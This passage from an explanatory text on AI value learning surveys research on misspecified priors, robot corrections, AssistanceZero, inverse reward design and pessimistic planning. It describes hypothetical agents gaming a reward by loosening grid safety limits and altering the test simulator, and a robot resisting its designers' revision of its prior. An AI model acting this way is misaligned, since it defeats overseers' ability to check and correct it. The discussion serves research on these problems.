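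The researchers had shown the participants which path to teach, so the study didn't test how well the method works with people's own, vaguer wishes. And when the arm learns little from a push it can't explain, it avoids learning something false but still doesn't learn what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues note that ideally the arm would also identify the missing feature and add it.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to complete demonstrations. Twelve people showed the arm how to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the arm had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, the arm correctly had little confidence in any of its hypotheses. From another, some of the paths also kept well clear of a laptop, and a single such path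 could make the arm confident that the person cared about the laptop. The arm also made the opposite mistake. It had a feature for closeness to the table, but people lowered the cup gradually, while the best path by the arm's measure went straight down. One such demonstration left the arm unsure, although all twelve together led it to the right answer.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a richer hypothesis space makes detection harder, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single input as the right behaviour plus a little noise. For example, suppose the tea robot also considers "always tea, with slips 40% of the time", and gives this the same 1% prior as "something else". The new hypothesis makes the 60 teas and 40 coffees about 7.5 times as likely as a coin toss does, so the warning disappears and the robot goes back to serving tea in the evening.

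### More goals than anyone could list

Detection matters less if the prior covers more possible goals. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. The game is based on Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. The assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both players gain 1 point each time either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose 1 point each time either does so wrongly.

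The assistant uses a neural network instead of listing the possible houses. For every position in the grid, the network predicts how likely each of ten block types is, given everything the person has done so far. It also predicts the person's next action. The assistant uses both predictions to search ahead for useful moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess and Go.

With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's own building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only about 3%. Sixteen real people then built houses alone, with each of these assistants, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. The new assistant also learned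 from corrections. After it built the walls too high and the person removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as its training houses. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can work with an enormous prior, but it does not show what happens when the person's goal lies outside that prior. For example, the assistant assumed that everyone wanted the house finished, so its prior excluded the goal of someone who mainly wanted to enjoy building the house themselves.

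The human model mattered as well. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, and the two that treated people as nearly rational predicted real players worst and produced the worst assistants. The best ones combined planning with imitation of five people recorded building houses. As in the work on learning human biases, the researchers knew these people's goals.

### Asking a language model what people care about

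Few tasks come with a ready-made set of goals. Language models have learned from a vast amount of writing about what people want, so they are a natural source for a prior. In robotics, researchers have mostly used them for the narrower task of judging which features matter.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* considers a person who teaches a robot to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The cup's distance from the laptop varies across the demonstrations. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to think about it. The robot picks out features that vary more than they would if the person were controlling them, and asks the person for new demonstrations that take those features into account. To avoid asking about irrelevant objects such as forks and apples, it first asks a language model which of eight features a typical person would care about.

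Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations improved the robot's behaviour by about 2% of the possible range when it named the neglected feature, but made it slightly worse when the robot asked for demonstrations without naming a feature. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. The filter also has a weakness, because the language model answers yes or no for each feature and the robot never asks about one that gets a no. That feature effectively has a prior probability of 0, so a mistake by the language model is as permanent as one by the designer.

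*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the neglected features to correct the robot's beliefs and choose which behaviours people should compare, but it still starts from a list of candidate features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) has people specify features in words and then show by demonstration how much they matter. This seems sensible, because "Keep away from the laptop" identifies a feature at once, while the robot may think a demonstration is about something else.

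Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a more ambitious use, in which one language model would play a person with a goal drawn from a large collection of written tasks, and another would judge whether the assistant had achieved it. A coding assistant would then have a reason to look for bugs that the user would never notice, because the judge's hidden tests might find them. Such a prior could cover far more than houses, but it would contain only goals that someone had written down. During training, the judge's interpretation of a task would replace the true utility function, so the assistant would also learn any misinterpretations.

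### The designer's reward as evidence

Designers who write a reward function usually have only certain situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. None of her test maps contains lava, so her reward function doesn't penalise it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through any lava it meets.

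Their robot treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. Its human model is a model of designers:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour on the test maps),

where a higher β means a more careful designer. On maps without lava, the robot behaves the same way whatever value lava has. Alice's function therefore says nothing about lava, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay as they were in the prior.

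The robot may still cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the reward for doing so. Suppose it thinks the reward for crossing is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and the reward for driving round is −1. Crossing has an average reward of 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample reward functions from its posterior and judge each plan by its worst reward under them. Crossing then scores −10 and driving round scores −1, so the robot drives round.

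In simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for each type of ground. It also did well with only raw sensor readings and no feature for lava. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier with categories only for grass, dirt and target, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The method makes the designer's oversight less dangerous, but the prior must still contain something close to the true reward function. If the robot described the ground only by its colour, perhaps no weighted sum of red, green and blue would capture what Alice wanted. The robot's caution would also lead it to avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

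### Planning for the worst candidate

A worst-case rule ignores how probable each candidate utility function is, which may seem wasteful. But the usual average depends on the scale of each function, which is also a weakness. Suppose the tea robot has heard "tea" once and can also serve nothing.

| | Tea | Coffee | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person wants tea (80%) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Person wants coffee (20%) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

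Tea has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and coffee −0.6, so the robot serves tea. Multiplying the coffee drinker's utilities by 10 doesn't change that person's preferences, but it changes tea's average to 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and coffee's to 1.2, so the robot serves coffee. The designer has to decide how a coffee drinker's disappointment compares with a tea drinker's, because their choices of drink don't determine this.

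Under the worst-case rule, tea and coffee each score −1 and serving nothing scores 0, so the robot serves nothing. It would still serve nothing if the coffee drinker's utilities were ten times larger, or if it were 99.9% sure that the person was a tea drinker.

The worst-case rule depends instead on where each function has its zero. Adding 2 to all the coffee drinker's utilities in the table again changes no preference, but tea now scores 1 in the worst case, coffee −1 and nothing 0, so the robot serves tea. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this problem and tried several zero points. Putting the zero at the robot's starting position makes the robot stay there when the candidates disagree strongly. A zero based on average behaviour on the training maps worked best, which they attribute to the test maps being so similar to the training maps.

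If every candidate gives inaction a utility of 0, the rule lets the robot act only when no candidate rates the action below doing nothing. If the true function is among the candidates, the robot's actions are therefore never worse in expectation than doing nothing, however small the true function's prior probability. The same holds if the true function is missing but is a sum of candidates with positive weights. If one candidate values only tidiness and another only quiet, the household robot that kept trading quiet for tidiness would refuse every such trade. It would avoid the enormous loss, but it would also miss the benefit of the first two trades. If the household cares about warmth, which neither candidate includes, the rule gives no protection.

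In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described a pessimistic agent that plans for the worst of its more probable world models and can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. They proved that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while it asks for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it is also unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models. The agent also receives its rewards from outside, so the result covers learning how the world works but not learning human values.

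Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in the same year, does not require any hypothesis to describe the whole world correctly. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. Suppose the tea robot has the hypothesis "tea in the morning, anything in the evening". In the evening, tea and coffee each score −1 in the worst case, while asking and then serving what the person asks for scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if the answer is reliable. The robot therefore serves tea in the morning and asks in the evening, even without a specific hypothesis that the person wants coffee in the evening. Someone still has to choose sets that are wide enough to contain the truth and narrow enough to be useful. For example, if the hypothesis also allowed every answer to be false, asking would be no better than guessing.

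A simpler form of caution is to limit what the agent can do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a very capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless that objective contains a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Their example is an agent that manages software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator that tests its code. An agent acting at random would probably do little harm, because its changes to the software would hardly ever be accepted. They also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

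In the theorem's model, the agent's objective depends on the world only through what the designer wants. The theorem does not cover a value learner that keeps asking people about the plans it is considering, but a learner that has stopped asking has a fixed objective of the kind the model describes.

### When people revise the prior

Designers don't have to get the prior right at the start, because they can watch what the agent does and add whatever the prior is missing. This is easy with the robot arm, which can't stop a programmer from editing its list of features. On Christiano's account of Russell's view, something similar could work for much more capable systems if cognitive science improved the prior as fast as AI advanced.

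Christiano doubts part of this. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, he expects ordinary progress in AI to make systems good at predicting people and matching expert performance. But as in the burnt toast example, designers couldn't learn from better predictions which choices are mistakes, and they would need to know that to revise the prior correctly.

The agent may also have a reason to prevent the revision. Suppose a person wants water, but the robot offers only tea or coffee, and the person says "tea" 80 times in 100. The robot's designers plan to add water to its hypotheses, after which it would learn to serve water. The robot is practically certain that tea is worth 1 and anything else −1. It therefore calculates that the revision would lose 2 on every drink, or 2,000 over the next thousand drinks, and it would accept any smaller loss to stop the designers. This is the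 problem of fully updated deference again, except that the agent resists a change to its prior rather than being switched off.

Adding a "something else" hypothesis helps with the person who switches to coffee in the evening. That robot concludes that its other two hypotheses are probably both wrong, so it has a reason to accept a better one if it expects people to supply one. But the addition doesn't help with the water drinker, whose answers are exactly what the robot expects from a tea drinker who makes a mistake one time in five. After 100 answers, the odds against "something else" are more than 10 billion to 1. The robot resists revision most when its wrong hypothesis fits the evidence well, which is also when the designers' other tests are least likely to reveal the error.

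Designers could avoid this conflict for a time by separating learning from action. One system would learn a utility function from people without acting on it, and people would examine and correct the function before any agent used it. The learning system would have no plans that a revision could disrupt. The designers would still need to recognise errors, which is hard if the function uses concepts they don't share. They would also need a way to correct the agent that acts on the function, because some errors will show up only once it acts.
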